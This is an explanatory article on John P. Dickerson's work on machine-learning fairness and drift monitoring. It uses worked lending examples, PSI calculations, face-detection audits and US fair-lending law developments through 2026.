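# John P. Dickerson's talks and interviews on fairness and the monitoring of deployed AI

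## Dickerson's career and the fairness measures he discusses

John P. Dickerson is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Mozilla.ai, which builds open-source AI software with money from the Mozilla Foundation. Before that he was a professor at the University of Maryland and co-founded Arthur, a New York company whose software monitors deployed machine learning models. Since 2019 he has argued in posts, talks and interviews that someone has to keep measuring what a model does after it is built, including whether it treats different groups of people fairly.

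### From market design to Mozilla.ai

Dickerson earned his undergraduate degrees, in mathematics and computer science, at Maryland. He finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2016 under the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *John Paul Dickerson* lists his dissertation as *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Matching and Barter Exchange*. His field was market design, whose practitioners write the rules that determine who gets what in a market or matching system. They try to make those rules produce a good result overall even when people act in their own interest. On a 2025 Stack Overflow podcast, *Open source is giving you choices with your agent systems*, Dickerson gave as examples how Uber makes its matches, how YouTube recommends and prices, and how Meta arranges a feed so that good information rises and advertisers still want to take part.

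Dickerson's thesis dealt with markets without money. The economist Alvin Roth, who sat on the thesis committee, posted Dickerson's summary on his blog as *John Dickerson will defend today* (2016). Participants in such a market each hold something indivisible and trade it directly with one partner, or through longer cycles and chains of barter. The application Dickerson worked on most was kidney exchange. A market designer has to choose what the system will maximise, and that choice largely determines who loses out, a problem closely related to fairness in machine learning.

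He joined the Maryland faculty in the autumn of 2016 and later won tenure. According to the biography for his talk *Do the Boring Stuff to Make Open Source AI Win* (2026), his lab there graduated 16 doctoral students and raised more than $10 million. The University of Maryland's *Featured Faculty* profile describes part of the lab's work as eliciting value judgments from the people a system affects and turning them into objectives for the system. The profile also lists him as Arthur's chief scientist, so he held the academic and commercial posts at the same time for some years.

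Arthur gives 2018 as its founding year and names Dickerson as a co-founder with Adam Wenchel, Liz O'Sullivan and Keegan Hines. The company launched publicly on 11 December 2019 with $3.3 million in seed funding, as Glover (2019) reported in *AI Monitoring Platform Arthur Launches With $3.3M in Seed Funding*. Its model-monitoring product continuously measured a deployed model's inputs, outputs and errors, and sent alerts when they changed. Priscilla Alexander told Chivot in *5 Q's for Priscilla Alexander, Vice President of Engineering at ArthurAI* that the software compared a model's outcomes across hundreds or thousands of subpopulations and estimated how much each input feature had contributed to a prediction. Such estimates are part of explainability, the ability to say, in terms a person can use, why a model gave a particular output. Alexander named healthcare, finance and insurance as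 industries with a long history of managing risk through statistical models. In *Discover and Govern AI Agents Across Your Organization*, Arthur now advertises a product that finds and checks a company's AI agents, which are systems that take several steps, often with software tools, to complete a task.

Dickerson moved to Mozilla.ai in mid-March 2025. The Mozilla Foundation had set up the company in 2023 with $30 million. In *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025), he told SiliconANGLE that his job was to turn a research lab into a business with revenue and outside investors. In October 2026 the company's home page, *We're building a future where AI works for you*, opened with two products. Otari routes and budgets an organisation's language-model traffic. Octonous carries out office tasks across a user's connected applications, and the user approves each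 action.

Dickerson's career matters to anyone weighing what he says, because his public arguments often lead to something his employer sells. Arthur's *Keep the Lights On* is a first-person post, evidently by Dickerson, since its author recalls writing the code that large kidney exchanges run. It begins by claiming that deployed models degrade, and within a few paragraphs it promotes Arthur's product as "the world's strongest model monitoring solution". *Team Arthur at NeurIPS-19* (2019), his report from that year's main machine learning conference, likewise ends with the need for better measurement and the metrics Arthur was choosing for its customers. He is open about his commercial interest. In *Mozilla.ai CEO Dickerson talks open source AI advantages*, he told TechTarget, "I'm leading an AI company that is selling an AI product," before dismissing as "complete B.S." any promise that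 AI can solve every problem. That interest doesn't make his arguments wrong, and people with nothing to sell can also measure whether models degrade.

### The surviving record

The record of his public statements is uneven. The firmest evidence is the writing under his own name, such as the 2019 conference report. Other company posts mention him without quoting him. For instance, Arthur's *Our top takeaways from NeurIPS 2020 on Responsible Machine Learning* describes his part only as hosting a workshop on dataset curation and security.

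The only full transcript of Dickerson speaking is from the Stack Overflow podcast, and it contains errors. When he talks about "stochastic" systems, the host apparently repeats the word, but the transcript has "sarcastic". It also has "expert restrictions on the video hardware" for what must have been export restrictions on Nvidia hardware. Odd phrases in the transcript may therefore be transcription errors. The SiliconANGLE and TechTarget interviews are edited. Both date from his time at Mozilla.ai, as does his session at the 2025 Agentic AI Summit. Mozilla.ai offers a recording of that session in *Building in the Open at Mozilla.ai*.

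Two other appearances are known only from descriptions. In *The Current State of Machine Learning Explainability*, a podcast from FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies technology in finance, he and Patrick Hall discussed credit underwriting, or deciding whom to lend to. Only the title and one undated sentence remain. This is the more regrettable gap because underwriting raises questions of both fairness and explanation. His 2026 talk on open-source AI has an abstract, which is evidence of what he planned to argue but not of what he said. AI Engineer's speaker profile, *John Dickerson*, summarises his views second-hand.

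### Individual and group fairness

The fairness research that Dickerson discusses usually starts from a protected attribute, a trait such as race, sex or age for which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that hiding the attribute from the model isn't enough, because other features, alone or together, often let the model predict it. Researchers therefore look at how the model's decisions affect people, but they disagree about how to do this.

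Individual fairness requires that similar people be treated similarly. Dickerson credits the idea to Dwork and colleagues, whose *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) states it as a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast an output may change as the input changes. Suppose d(x, y) measures how different two loan applicants are for the purpose of lending, and a model gives each a probability of approval. The two probabilities may then differ by no more than d(x, y). Somebody has to decide how different a nurse with two late payments is from a builder with none, and Hardt and colleagues note that a suitable measure can be hard to find in practice.

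Group fairness requires only that some statistic, such as an approval rate or an error rate, be equal across groups. It doesn't require comparing individuals, but someone has to choose the groups. Dickerson warned in 2019 that a model that is fair to each race and each sex may still behave unexpectedly towards people of a particular combination of race and sex.

Three statistics come up repeatedly. In a lending example, A is the applicant's group, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means the applicant is approved. Demographic parity means that the rate of favourable decisions, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A), is the same for every group. Equal opportunity means that the true positive rate, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A), is the same for every group, so people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so people who would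 default have the same chance of approval whatever their group.

### A lending example

A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. Of these, 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay a loan. The lender's model produces these results at launch.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Applicants who would default | 40 | 60 |
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 32 |
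| Approved, would default | 6 | 9 |
| True positive rate | 48/60 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 6/40 = 15% | 9/60 = 15% |
| Approval rate | 54% | 41% |

The loan decisions satisfy equalized odds and therefore equal opportunity. A creditworthy applicant has an 80% chance of a loan in either group. The decisions don't satisfy demographic parity, because the two groups' overall approval rates differ by 13 percentage points.

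The arithmetic behind the gap is simple. A group's approvals come partly from its repayers and partly from its defaulters, so its approval rate equals

false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × repayment rate.

Here the approval rate is 15% plus 65% of the repayment rate, which gives 54% for group A, where 60% would repay, and 41% for group B, where 40% would. The model treats repayers the same in both groups, and likewise defaulters, so the gap arises only because group A has more repayers, whom the model is more likely to approve. The gap would close only if the groups repaid at the same rate or if the true and false positive rates were equal, in which case the model could not tell a repayer from a defaulter. Improving the model widens the gap. A perfect model would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, a gap of 20 points.

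Hardt and colleagues consider it a serious flaw that demographic parity rules out even a model that is never wrong. They also repeat an objection from Dwork and colleagues, that the lender could reach parity by approving 13 more people in group B even if all 13 will default. Group B would then have 54 approvals, and 22 of those loans would fail.

But a defender of demographic parity could reply that if group B repays less often because earlier lenders charged it more, a measure based on repayment builds the effects of that treatment into the fairness test. The table can't settle whether earlier lending caused any difference in repayment.

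Under equalized odds, approved applicants also default at different rates in the two groups. Of the 54 people the lender approves in group A, 6 default (about 11%), compared with 9 of the 41 approved in group B (about 22%). Someone who looked only at the approved loans might conclude that the approval standard was too lenient for group B. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score whose predicted risks are accurate within each group will not, in general, satisfy equalized odds. A model that satisfies equalized odds can also fail the "80% rule" for disparate impact. Under a common reading of that rule, one group's approval rate should be more than four fifths of the other's, and here the ratio is 41 to 54, or 76%.

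The same tensions appear in real credit data. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. When they applied one cut-off score to everybody, black applicants who would not have defaulted qualified much less often than white or Asian ones. When they set cut-offs to achieve demographic parity, the disadvantage reversed. The cut-offs for equal opportunity lay between these two. They still differed by race, so two people with identical scores could get different decisions, which is hard to reconcile with individual fairness if similarity is judged by score. *Fairness Through Awareness* partly reconciles individual fairness with demographic parity by showing that the first leads to the second when the groups are close enough under the chosen measure of similarity. When the groups are far apart, a lender has to give up some of one to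 get the other.

All of the group measures have a limitation that matters for monitoring. They use only the decisions or scores, the outcomes and the group labels, and Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious". This is convenient for a company like Arthur. Alexander told Chivot that 90 percent of its metrics did not require any understanding of a model's insides. But these measures can miss differences that matter, as Hardt and colleagues show with two constructed cases. In one, the score draws on something like the language an applicant speaks at home, which stands in for the protected attribute. In the other, it uses only something like income, which predicts repayment directly and happens to differ between groups. Many people would call the first score profiling and the second reasonable, yet the joint statistics of score, outcome and group are identical in the two cases, so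 no test that relies on them can distinguish the two.

The invented example is also simpler than real lending because it assumes that the lender knows who would have repaid. A real lender would never find out whether the 46 people it turned away in group A or the 59 in group B would have repaid, so it could not calculate either error rate exactly.

### Data drift and concept drift

The figures in the table describe the model at launch, and they can change even if nobody touches the model. Data drift is a change over time in the distribution of a model's inputs, written P(X). For example, a lender that starts advertising to students will see younger applicants with shorter credit histories. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between the inputs and the outcome, written P(y | X). After interest rates rise, for example, applicants may have the same incomes and debts as before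 while fewer of them manage to repay.

*Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that researchers use "data drift" and "concept drift" interchangeably, and that some call data drift "virtual" concept drift and then drop the adjective. This confusion matters in practice because many methods presented as detectors of concept drift monitor only the inputs, on the assumption that both kinds of drift will occur together. Such a detector would report nothing after the interest-rate rise. The lender would have to wait for the loan outcomes, which can take a while. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, the record of who had defaulted covered the following 18 to 24 months.

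## The gap between fairness research and industry practice, 2019 to 2022

By late 2019 researchers had many definitions of fairness, but Dickerson worried that people who build and run models in companies might not want them or be able to use them. His report on that year's NeurIPS conference describes a workshop called "Minding the Gap: Between Fairness and Ethics", where his Arthur co-founder Liz O'Sullivan sat on a panel. Practitioners and others from outside machine learning attended, and according to Dickerson they discussed a "gulf" between what the standard definitions offer and what practitioners want, or would at least find practical in their daily work.

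Dickerson counted himself among the researchers who had to close the gap, though without accepting blame for it. He wrote that the community, "including myself", had "started to address this divide" but still had a lot to do.

Dickerson saw drawbacks in both main types of fairness definition. Group fairness is quite easy to enforce but can neglect subgroups, while individual fairness protects each person but can be hard to define and build into a model. One of his favourite talks at the conference, by Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania, offered what he called a "natural middle ground". Nobody has to pick the groups in advance, and each person gets some guarantee on average, though not in every decision. That could help a lender that doesn't know which subgroups to check, but the lender would still need to find out what its customers or regulators regard as fair.

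### Dickerson's three requests

The report ends with three kinds of work Dickerson wanted to see more of. The first was a feedback loop between researchers and stakeholders, meaning the people who use a system or live with its decisions. He thought this was the only way to settle on meaningful definitions of fairness for different fields.

He also wanted researchers to study fairness constraints in systems that change over time. For example, a lender might reach demographic parity by approving extra applicants who then default. The defaults would damage those people's credit records, so the next model might rate their group as riskier than before, an effect that a test on launch day would miss.

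Dickerson's third request was "measuring things". He wanted live systems to track fairness, bias, diversity and explainability alongside accuracy. Arthur's staff constantly debated which metrics to show by default, which to calculate in advance but keep hidden, which to calculate only on request, and which to let customers define.

Some of this work was already under way. A post from Arthur on the 2020 conference, which Dickerson didn't write, lists research on the long-term effects of fairness constraints and on fairness when the data shift. It also notes that most open-source fairness software handled only yes-or-no decisions and a single protected attribute. A lender that set interest rates, or wanted to check race and sex together, would have found little software it could use.

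The same post describes the workshop on dataset curation and security that Dickerson hosted with colleagues from several universities and IBM. Fairness researchers, researchers who study attacks on models, and policy specialists discussed what it means to call a model robust. Little survives of his 2021 talk in San Diego. HDSI's listing, *Deep Learning for Market Design*, mentions fairness, robustness and expressiveness in its subtitle, but the abstract breaks off after a few words about revenue-maximising auctions and doesn't explain what he meant by a fair auction.

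### What practitioners reported

Good evidence for Dickerson's diagnosis already existed, mostly from researchers at Microsoft. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then ran an anonymous survey and analysed 267 responses.

Interviews and a survey showed that researchers and product teams were often trying to fix different things. Most research took the training data as given and tried to correct the model, whereas most interviewees thought the data were the best place to start. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, the most common remedy. One engineer worked on essay-grading software that needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students to score such students fairly,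 but the data contained very few. To find more, the team had to decide which schools to collect from and which essays were worth paying someone to score.

The survey also supports Dickerson's call for measurement. Only about 70 people got the question on fairness metrics, and 23% of them said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had such metrics. Across the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after deployment.

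Many teams couldn't calculate the standard group fairness measures because they didn't know which group each user belonged to. A team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, found it buggy and decided not to use it. Of the respondents asked about this problem, 70% said that tools for checking fairness without individual demographic data would be very or extremely useful.

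Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and sought out interviewees whose products the press had criticised, so their participants may have cared about fairness more than most. Even so, 36% of survey respondents said their team didn't prioritise fairness at all, and better definitions of fairness would do little for those teams.

### What the public understood

Dickerson helped test whether ordinary people can understand definitions of fairness. For *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), Saha, Schumann and colleagues ran two online surveys of US adults. Each participant read about a decision, such as whom to hire, and a fairness rule in everyday language, then answered nine questions about the rule.

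The first survey had 147 participants and tested only demographic parity. The average score was 6.2 out of 9. The researchers randomly assigned the second survey's 349 participants to one of four rules: demographic parity, equalized odds, equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates. The last rule is equivalent to equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, because the false negative rate, the share of qualified people whom the employer turns down, is 100% minus the true positive rate.

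The average score in the second survey was 53%, after the researchers dropped questions that didn't fit well with the rest. Seven of the original nine questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have earned nearly half marks. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. Scores were 11 points lower for the rule about false negative rates than for demographic parity. Saha and colleagues suspected that participants were confused about why an employer would turn down qualified people at all. But the score for that rule was based on only four questions, compared with seven for demographic parity, so the choice of questions may explain part of the difference.

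Two other results complicate Dickerson's feedback loop. In the second survey, people's confidence that they understood the rule was unrelated to their scores. Those who understood a rule better also tended to like it less, though the correlation was weak (about 0.11). A company that asked people whether they approved of its fairness rule might therefore hear the least criticism from those who had misunderstood it. The participants were members of the public, so the study didn't measure how well practitioners understand the definitions.

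### Why a fair correction can break lending law

The gap is clearest in lending, because lenders must comply with a law much older than the research. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bars US lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff must first show the harm. The lender can respond that the rule serves a legitimate business need, and the plaintiff can then argue that the lender refused a less discriminatory alternative.

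In *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022), Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (the last two both then at Arthur) compared the researchers' definitions with this law. They found that equal opportunity fits the precedents well, since higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare approval rates among qualified applicants. Demographic parity fits less well because it compares all applicants. Individual fairness resembles the legal idea that lenders should treat "similarly situated" applicants alike.

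They were less hopeful about causal definitions, which depend on whether a decision would have been different had the applicant belonged to another group. These definitions need assumptions that nobody can check against the data, and the authors doubted that they would translate easily into enforcement or compliance. In 2019 Dickerson had been more enthusiastic, writing that causal and counterfactual reasoning were becoming the basis for fair automated systems, though he was discussing machine learning in general.

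A lender that measures equal opportunity may still be unable to enforce it. Suppose it approves everyone who scores at least 650, which includes 80% of the creditworthy applicants in group A but only 70% in group B. Hardt and colleagues proposed fixing this by giving each group its own cut-off. If a cut-off of 630 brings group B up to 80%, the decisions satisfy equal opportunity. But an applicant who scores 640 then gets a loan only if she is in group B, so the lender has to look up her group to decide. ECOA prohibits that use of a protected attribute. Kumar and colleagues therefore thought that methods that need the attribute at the moment of decision were unlikely to be widely used in lending.

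The law was less clear about using the attribute only in training. A lender could use the race of past borrowers to build a fairer model that would not use a new applicant's race as an input. Some legal scholars feared this would still count as disparate treatment or resemble a quota. Pauline Kim argued that lenders may remove bias from a process, for example by correcting skewed data, but that anything close to a quota would invite scrutiny. Kumar and colleagues saw "a legal path forward" for some methods and urged the agencies to issue guidance.

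Lenders also could not easily get the data. Outside mortgages, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, generally barred them from asking applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex. It let them ask voluntary questions for self-testing, but few did, possibly because they feared that the answers would help someone sue them. Regulators sometimes estimated race from surnames and addresses instead.

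Deleting inputs that correlate with race doesn't solve the problem either. Kumar and colleagues cite Talia Gillis's finding that the variables in mortgage records together predict race better than zip code does.

### Explaining a refusal

Complex models also make it harder to explain why an applicant was refused credit, which US lenders are required to do. In a simple linear model, the weight on each input shows how much it counts. For more complex models, Kumar and colleagues describe a long-running dispute over how to measure an input's importance. One method measures how far the output moves when the input changes, another measures how much the input improves the model, and a third measures its contribution alongside every possible combination of the other inputs. If income and savings rise together, these methods may divide importance between them differently, so a lender's choice of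 method could change the reason it gives an applicant.

Dickerson discussed this field with Patrick Hall, co-founder of the firm bnh.ai, on the FinRegLab podcast. According to an older listing, FinRegLab's *Podcasts & Webinars*, they covered why trustworthy AI matters in financial services, how people were using explainability techniques on complex models, and what the next advances might address. The listing doesn't show which techniques either man trusted. In another episode of the series, guests from FICO and Wells Fargo argued for models that are transparent from the start and discussed the limits of some explainability methods.

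### Lenders' fairness programmes in 2026

The gap in lending persisted after Dickerson left Arthur. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders test for discrimination. All the interviewees at institutions covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated team, and lenders had formal testing procedures. By contrast, few product teams in 2018 had any fairness metrics. Interviewees credited the lenders' practices mainly to regulators' regular examinations. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

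Lenders rarely used the researchers' methods to correct the disparities they found. Most removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest among those that performed within 1 or 2% of the original. Many avoided methods that use group data in training, because they feared a claim of disparate treatment and regulators hadn't fully endorsed such methods. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues had wanted the agencies to resolve this uncertainty, but it still deterred lenders.

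Many lenders also kept demographic data away from the people who built the models. One engineer said model builders would learn only that they had to change a model, without seeing the analysis that showed what was wrong. Another lender gave its builders an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could run it, in case repeated runs let them indirectly use the demographic data.

Executives could also reject a fairer model as too expensive, and some modellers refused to accept even a tiny loss of accuracy. One outside specialist found this refusal inconsistent, because the same firms might let drift reduce a model's performance by 2.5 or 5% before retraining it.

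These are participants' own accounts, and the researchers recruited partly through their professional networks, but the accounts suggest that Dickerson's 2019 diagnosis was incomplete. He had asked for better communication and measurement, but lenders already measured disparities and some staff knew the newer methods well. Legal caution and business incentives kept those methods out of use.

There is less new evidence from other industries. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) also describes a mismatch between research and practice in its literature review, but the evidence comes from Holstein and colleagues and a 2021 study.

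### Fair-lending law in late 2026

When Kumar and colleagues wrote, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces ECOA, seemed likely to pursue disparate impact more aggressively. On 22 April 2026 the bureau instead published a rule that removes disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. In August, Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing such claims.

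The rule closes off another option that Kumar and colleagues had suggested, the special credit programmes that ECOA lets lenders set up for disadvantaged groups. Such a programme could have suited a lender that was nervous about changing its main model. NCLC (2026), a consumer-law group that opposes the rule, thinks for-profit lenders have practically lost this option.

Disparate treatment is still prohibited, so using separate cut-offs for each group is as risky as before. Lenders now have less reason to look for disparities. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could create legal risk. According to the Government Accountability Office's 2026 report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, the bureau expects lower compliance costs but acknowledges that some consumers may find it harder to get credit.

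The rule doesn't settle what the statute means. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read ECOA as covering disparate impact, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on the point. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, the court's conservative majority may well reject that reading. Fair-housing groups and two firms that specialise in discrimination testing sued over the rule in May. As Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed a second case on 29 October. The plaintiffs in the first case didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, so lenders have to follow the new rule while the two sides exchange written arguments, which are due to finish on 12 January 2027.

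## Monitoring models after deployment, 2021 to 2023

In 2019 Dickerson wanted companies to measure fairness in live systems. By February 2023 he was telling them they had little choice, because a model that works well at launch will get worse. "A 'perfect' deployed model today is not a perfect model tomorrow," he wrote in *Keep the Lights On*, a post for Arthur. He blamed changes in the model's inputs, such as those that followed the pandemic's effect on restaurants or a surge in demand after viral marketing, and added that these changes could hurt some groups more than others.

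The post contains no measurements, and a few examples don't show that every model degrades. Some may run for years without degrading if their inputs stay stable. Dickerson relied mostly on his experience with kidney exchanges.

### Four problems from kidney exchange

A patient who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but isn't compatible. A kidney exchange looks for other pairs in the same position, so that each donor can give to another pair's patient. Dickerson had worked on these exchanges for more than 13 years, and their committees used his matching code to predict the effects of proposed policies. He had learned that it wasn't enough to write code that finds the "optimal" matches and then let it run day after day.

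One problem was uncertain inputs. The code might lack an important variable or give a factor the wrong weight, and its designers might not know whether a transplant centre was reliable.

The code was also brittle when conditions changed. During the pandemic, fewer living people donated organs, because they were afraid to enter hospitals or because transplant centres lacked capacity. Dickerson asked how this affected transplant rates, and how it affected fairness if the pandemic hit some populations harder, but he gave no figures.

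Doctors, patients, donors and lawyers also had to understand the results, and Dickerson worried that they wouldn't, because the statistics were complicated and kept changing. In a survey he co-wrote in 2020, people averaged 53% on questions about fairness rules, which suggests he was right. More monitoring alone doesn't solve this problem, since it produces more statistics.

Finally, a model could be systematically unfair to some groups, because maximising the overall total may leave a few people worse off. For example, an exchange that maximises the number of transplants might pass over patients who match few donors. This could happen from the first day, before anything has drifted. Monitoring would reveal it, but someone would still have to decide how many transplants to give up to help those patients.

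### The face-detection audits

Dickerson had firmer evidence of uneven failure from his work at Maryland, although the post doesn't mention it. The evidence concerned face detection, the software that finds the faces in a photo. Face recognition, which works out whose face it is, depends on face detection. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) took 66,662 photos from four existing datasets and made 75 damaged copies of each, using 15 kinds of damage, including blur, snow and digital noise, at five levels of severity. In May 2021 they ran the originals and the copies, 5,066,312 images in total, through services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

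They counted an error whenever a service found a different number of faces in the damaged copy than in the original. Every service made errors on at least 7% of the damaged images in every dataset, and error rates were higher for older people throughout. In the only dataset that recorded skin type and lighting, the error rate was 9.7% for people with darker skin and 8.5% for people with lighter skin. Lighting made a bigger difference, with error rates of 12.5% in dim light and 7.8% in bright light. In three of the four datasets, error rates were slightly higher for people who looked masculine than for people who looked feminine.

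The follow-up, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022), added three academic models and a more precise measure based on where each system placed its box around a face. It compared six models on four datasets. Masculine-looking people fared worse in 19 of the 24 pairings of model and dataset, and feminine-looking people in four. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work on face recognition had found bias against women. They guessed that hairstyles might affect how much of the picture a head takes up, but couldn't test this. All six models did worse on darker skin.

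The commercial models were generally no less biased than the academic ones, whose developers had made no attempt at fairness. According to VentureBeat's *Bias persists in face detection systems from Amazon, Microsoft, and Google*, a Google Cloud director called the 2021 audit "a great example of a novel assessment".

These results support Dickerson's claim that a change in inputs can hurt some groups more than others. For example, a company might test a camera system on clear photos and then install it in a badly lit corridor. But harder conditions didn't always widen the gaps between groups. In the 2021 audit, the odds of an error were 9% higher for people with darker skin in bright light and only 3% higher in dim light.

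Both audits also treated a system's output on the original photo as correct, so a system that missed the same face in the original and in every damaged copy would have had a perfect score. Each audit tested the systems only once, so it couldn't show whether they got worse over time.

### Monitoring step by step

To detect decline, a company first needs a baseline. Arthur's *Data Drift Metrics* recommends a reference dataset, a representative sample of the expected inputs. The company then logs the live model's inputs and decisions. It also has to record which groups people belong to, because Arthur's software doesn't infer this.

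Next it compares recent inputs with the baseline. One common measure of data drift is the population stability index (PSI). A lender might sort applicants into bands by length of credit history. If p is a band's share of applicants at baseline and q is its share now, then

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p),

where the sum covers all the bands. A band whose share hasn't changed adds nothing. A band that has grown or shrunk adds a positive amount, because the two factors are then either both positive or both negative.

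Suppose the lender advertises to students, and the mix of applicants changes like this.

| Credit history | Baseline | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| 2 to 10 years | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Over 10 years | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |

It is harder to say whether a PSI of 0.20 should trigger an alert. Arthur's *Monitoring Production ML Model Inputs Practically and Efficiently* gives 0.3 as an example of an alert level, then criticises any such fixed number as arbitrary. With 100 new applicants and three bands, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.02, so the students' arrival is a real change that an alert level of 0.3 would miss.

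Arthur considered two ways to set the alert level automatically. One was to draw many random samples from the baseline, measure the drift in each, and set the alert at or near the highest value. This was too slow to repeat for every feature of every model. The company preferred a formula that estimates the average drift that chance alone would produce, or an upper bound on that average. The formula is fast, but the drift in ordinary samples often exceeds the average, so an alert set close to it would go off too often. The post mentions adding a margin to allow for this but suggests the margin may not be worth the extra computation.

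Comparing inputs also can't detect concept drift, such as the effect of a rise in interest rates. When the true outcomes aren't available, Arthur suggests in its documentation watching for changes in the model's predictions instead. But that would also miss the effect of the rate rise, because a model gives the same scores to the same inputs.

For that reason the company also needs to calculate error rates for each group once it knows the outcomes. Arthur's *Fairness Metrics* describes a system in which the customer picks one group as the standard and decides how far the others may differ from it. A red exclamation mark appears when a group exceeds the limit.

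After an alert, someone has to find the cause. The drift may be real, or a data supplier may have started recording missing values as −1, in which case retraining the model would be the wrong response. Arthur's software shows how much each feature has drifted alongside how much the model relies on it, so that staff can start with the changes most likely to matter. After making a correction, they have to check again. Alexander warned Chivot that making a model fairer to one group may make it slightly worse for another.

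AWS's *Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* gives much the same advice as Arthur, and adds that the baseline should cover busy periods and seasonal changes.

### The lender after launch

The hypothetical lender from the first section approved 80% of creditworthy applicants in each group at launch. Later it receives another 100 applications from each group. The same numbers would repay as before, but more of the creditworthy applicants in group B now have short credit histories, which the model scores low. With everything else unchanged, it approves only 26 of group B's 40 creditworthy applicants, down from 32.

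| | At launch | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, both groups | 82.5% | 79.5% |
| Group A true positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Group B true positive rate | 80% | 65% |
| Group B approval rate | 41% | 35% |
| Group B defaults among approved | 9/41 = 22% | 9/35 = 26% |

A lender that watched only overall accuracy would see a drop of three percentage points and might ignore it, even though a creditworthy applicant's chance of getting a loan in group B had fallen from 80% to 65%.

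The gap between the groups is now 15 points, but it could be a fluke. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by chance, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 60 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 40) ≈ 0.091,

or 9.1 points. The gap is about 1.6 standard errors, and analysts usually want about two before they take a difference seriously. If the model really treated the groups alike, a gap this large would still turn up about one time in ten. With ten times as many applicants and the same percentages, the standard error would fall to 2.9 points and the gap would be about 5.2 standard errors, which is almost impossible to put down to chance.

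Small lenders, and small groups at large lenders, may therefore wait a long time for a clear answer. Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. A lender that compared 1,000 subgroups using a limit of two standard errors would get nearly 50 even if it treated them all equally.

Input monitoring wouldn't help much here. If the six extra rejections came from six people moving from the middle band of credit history to the lowest, the PSI for all 200 applicants would be about 0.006. For group B alone it would be about 0.02, roughly what chance would produce.

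As at launch, a real lender wouldn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid, so it couldn't calculate the fall from 80% to 65%. Even for the loans it grants, the lender has to wait to check the model's predictions. Arthur gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone will repay within a year, which the lender can't check until a year has passed.

The data available to the lender are misleading. Group B's approval rate immediately falls by 6 points, but that is less than one standard error and could mean only that fewer good applicants applied. A year later, the lender learns that the default rate among approved borrowers in group B has risen from 22% to 26%. It might conclude that it was too lenient and tighten the rules for those applicants, when in fact it has been rejecting too many people who would repay. It could discover this by approving a small random sample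 of the applicants it would normally reject, but some of them would default.

### Changing the threshold or the scores

If the lender does discover the problem, it can give group B a lower cut-off score. Arthur's *Making models more fair* explains the advantage of this method, which is that the lender doesn't have to retrain the model. Arthur's *Bias Mitigation* describes a tool that looks for suitable cut-offs under demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. The tool works only for yes-or-no decisions.

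Suppose that with the lower cut-off, the lender approves the six creditworthy applicants whom the model had started to reject, along with six who will default. Group B's true positive rate returns to 80%, so the decisions satisfy equal opportunity again. But its false positive rate rises from 15% to 25%, while group A's stays at 15%, so the decisions don't satisfy equalized odds. Overall accuracy remains 79.5%, because the lender has gained six right decisions and six wrong ones. Equalized odds is harder to achieve because both rates have to match, so Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that also adjusts thresholds, handles it separately.

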